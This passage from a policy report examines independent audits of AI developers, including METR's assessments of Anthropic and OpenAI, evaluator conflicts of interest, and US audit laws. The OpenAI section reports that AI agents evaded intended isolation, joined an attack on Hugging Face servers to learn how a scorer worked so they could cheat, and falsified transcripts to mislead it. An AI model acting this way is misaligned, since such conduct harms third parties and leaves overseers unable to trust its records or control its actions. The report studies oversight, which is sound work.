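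In a light review at Company D, one reviewer might read the documents the company selected and report to its managers. In a heavier one, the reviewers might search the deployment log themselves, interview engineers and publish their conclusions before the company released its next model. Both could be called "third-party review", so a reader has to find out which kind took place.

The paper lists drawbacks for the company, including the cost, the risk of leaks and damage to its reputation. According to the paper, practices from other industries can reduce these drawbacks but not remove them.

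A compliance review would suit some of the disputes of 2025 and 2026. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI for the missing risk tiers before it released its new models, or asked xAI where its policy exempted coding models. But the result depends on the company's own framework, so a company that promises very little can easily pass.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of what outsiders can learn with unusually deep access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there over 11 weeks, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts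 and staff interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, so it worked from records and from what people told it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and the team was not unanimous. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

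METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

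In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

But readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers, a reason METR reported without endorsing. METR said the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

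A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold training details from competitors, particularly if the aim is to slow the race between them. That reason is weaker when applied to public authorities that can keep a secret. As a middle course, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

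A change to the audit's scope may matter more than the redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Claims of a slowdown depend on that split, and Anthropic's published shares are still its own estimates.

### METR at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI brought in several outside organisations. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these included CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, which validated key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed how the models had behaved.

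METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found while working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to share messages during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 took part in an attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat on the test.

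OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes, so METR was unlikely to settle the dispute over who noticed the intrusion first.

The investigators improved the evidence by pointing out problems with it, whereas someone who only read the original files would have had no chance to ask for more. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. METR's first report raised questions about how the company had put its datasets together, so OpenAI invited the investigators back to clarify them. After a second report noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

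Even the fuller set had gaps, and the agents had falsified some of it. They had learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, because they believed the scorer would read the transcripts. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The set also contained far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

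| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks | Six days on site |
| Main evidence | Internal metrics, benchmark scores, about 15 interviews | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Limits on scope | Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides its computing | OpenAI set the dates and excluded its own response |
| Payment to METR | None, but free use of models | None, but about $400,000 of free model credits |
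| Redactions | A majority of the most informative evidence | Nothing else important, except where the report says so |

Some readers thought OpenAI's terms were much too restrictive. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with full editorial independence. They thought the law should require it after serious incidents if companies wouldn't offer it.

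METR in effect replies that a limited investigation is better than none. It praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders early and answering their questions. It would like future investigations to go further, for example by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

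### Independence without a fee

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat case. The free credits are a smaller concern because METR spent them on experiments with OpenAI's models, which makes them more like access to a laboratory than a fee. But an evaluator that can't afford $400,000 of computing depends on the company for it.

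METR also depends on companies for access. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A paid auditor who wants to keep a client has much the same problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't provide an effective check on the company. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

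METR does have less authority than a bank supervisor, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor but Anthropic could decline METR's requests and end part of METR's work. Social ties between METR and the company are also a weakness. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Still, METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator that had simply taken the company's side would be unlikely to do.

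Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture partners with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own business as well as Anthropic's.

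### Who may audit under the new rules

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of this kind. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Developers won't be able to cancel these audits when they become inconvenient, as they can under METR's arrangements. But the conflict of interest remains if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

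As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The state could refuse to approve auditors who lack the skills or have close ties to a developer, but developers would still have a reason to look for the approved organisation with the lowest standards. Gujarat's auditors also had official certification, and more than a quarter of their readings were false passes.

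The White House accord of September 2026 moves faster but requires less. Signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

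The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. A company will therefore negotiate the terms of its audit before anyone knows what standard the auditor should apply. This favours the company, which can agree to a narrow scope in December and say in February that it has met its commitment.

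None of the three combines the measures that worked in Gujarat, where an outside body assigned the auditors, a common fund paid them and a second team repeated some of their work. A regulator could do something similar by charging each large developer a fee, choosing its auditor from an approved list and paying another organisation to redo a random part of each audit.

### Working from the developer's logs

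If Body B returned to Company D as an auditor and had to work mainly from the company's own records, its chances of finding a problem would depend on whether it had something to compare each record with.

| Problem at Company D | What Body B could compare | Would it find the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer entered 13 per cent utilisation instead of 40 | The original readings from the monitoring software | Very likely, unless someone changed those too |
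| The compute figure leaves out a month of earlier training | Bills for chips, saved checkpoints and engineers' accounts | Probably, if it can look beyond the project's own files |
| The company reported the best of five tests | The server's log of all test requests | Probably, if the tests ran on a server whose log it can see |
| Clinics use a later version than the one tested | Hashes of the tested and deployed weights | Yes, if Body B controls how the program computes them |
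| One setting turned off both the filter and its log | The number of requests served and the number the filter checked | Only if it thinks to compare the two |

The last row resembles the gap that Anthropic found in its own filters. An auditor could not have found that gap in the log of flagged requests, but would probably have noticed it by comparing the totals for each platform. This comparison takes no advanced technology, but the auditor needs to see more than the log the company offers.

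An auditor is most useful against mistakes, omissions and generous interpretations that people inside the company may no longer notice or may not want to raise. It is much less useful against a company that sets out to deceive it and controls every record the auditor sees. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

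If Company D kept its logs for only six months, the EU minimum for high-risk systems, an auditor who came once a year would find half the year's entries deleted. Besides collecting daily hashes, Body B could ask for a random sample of entries every month, while Company D still had them.
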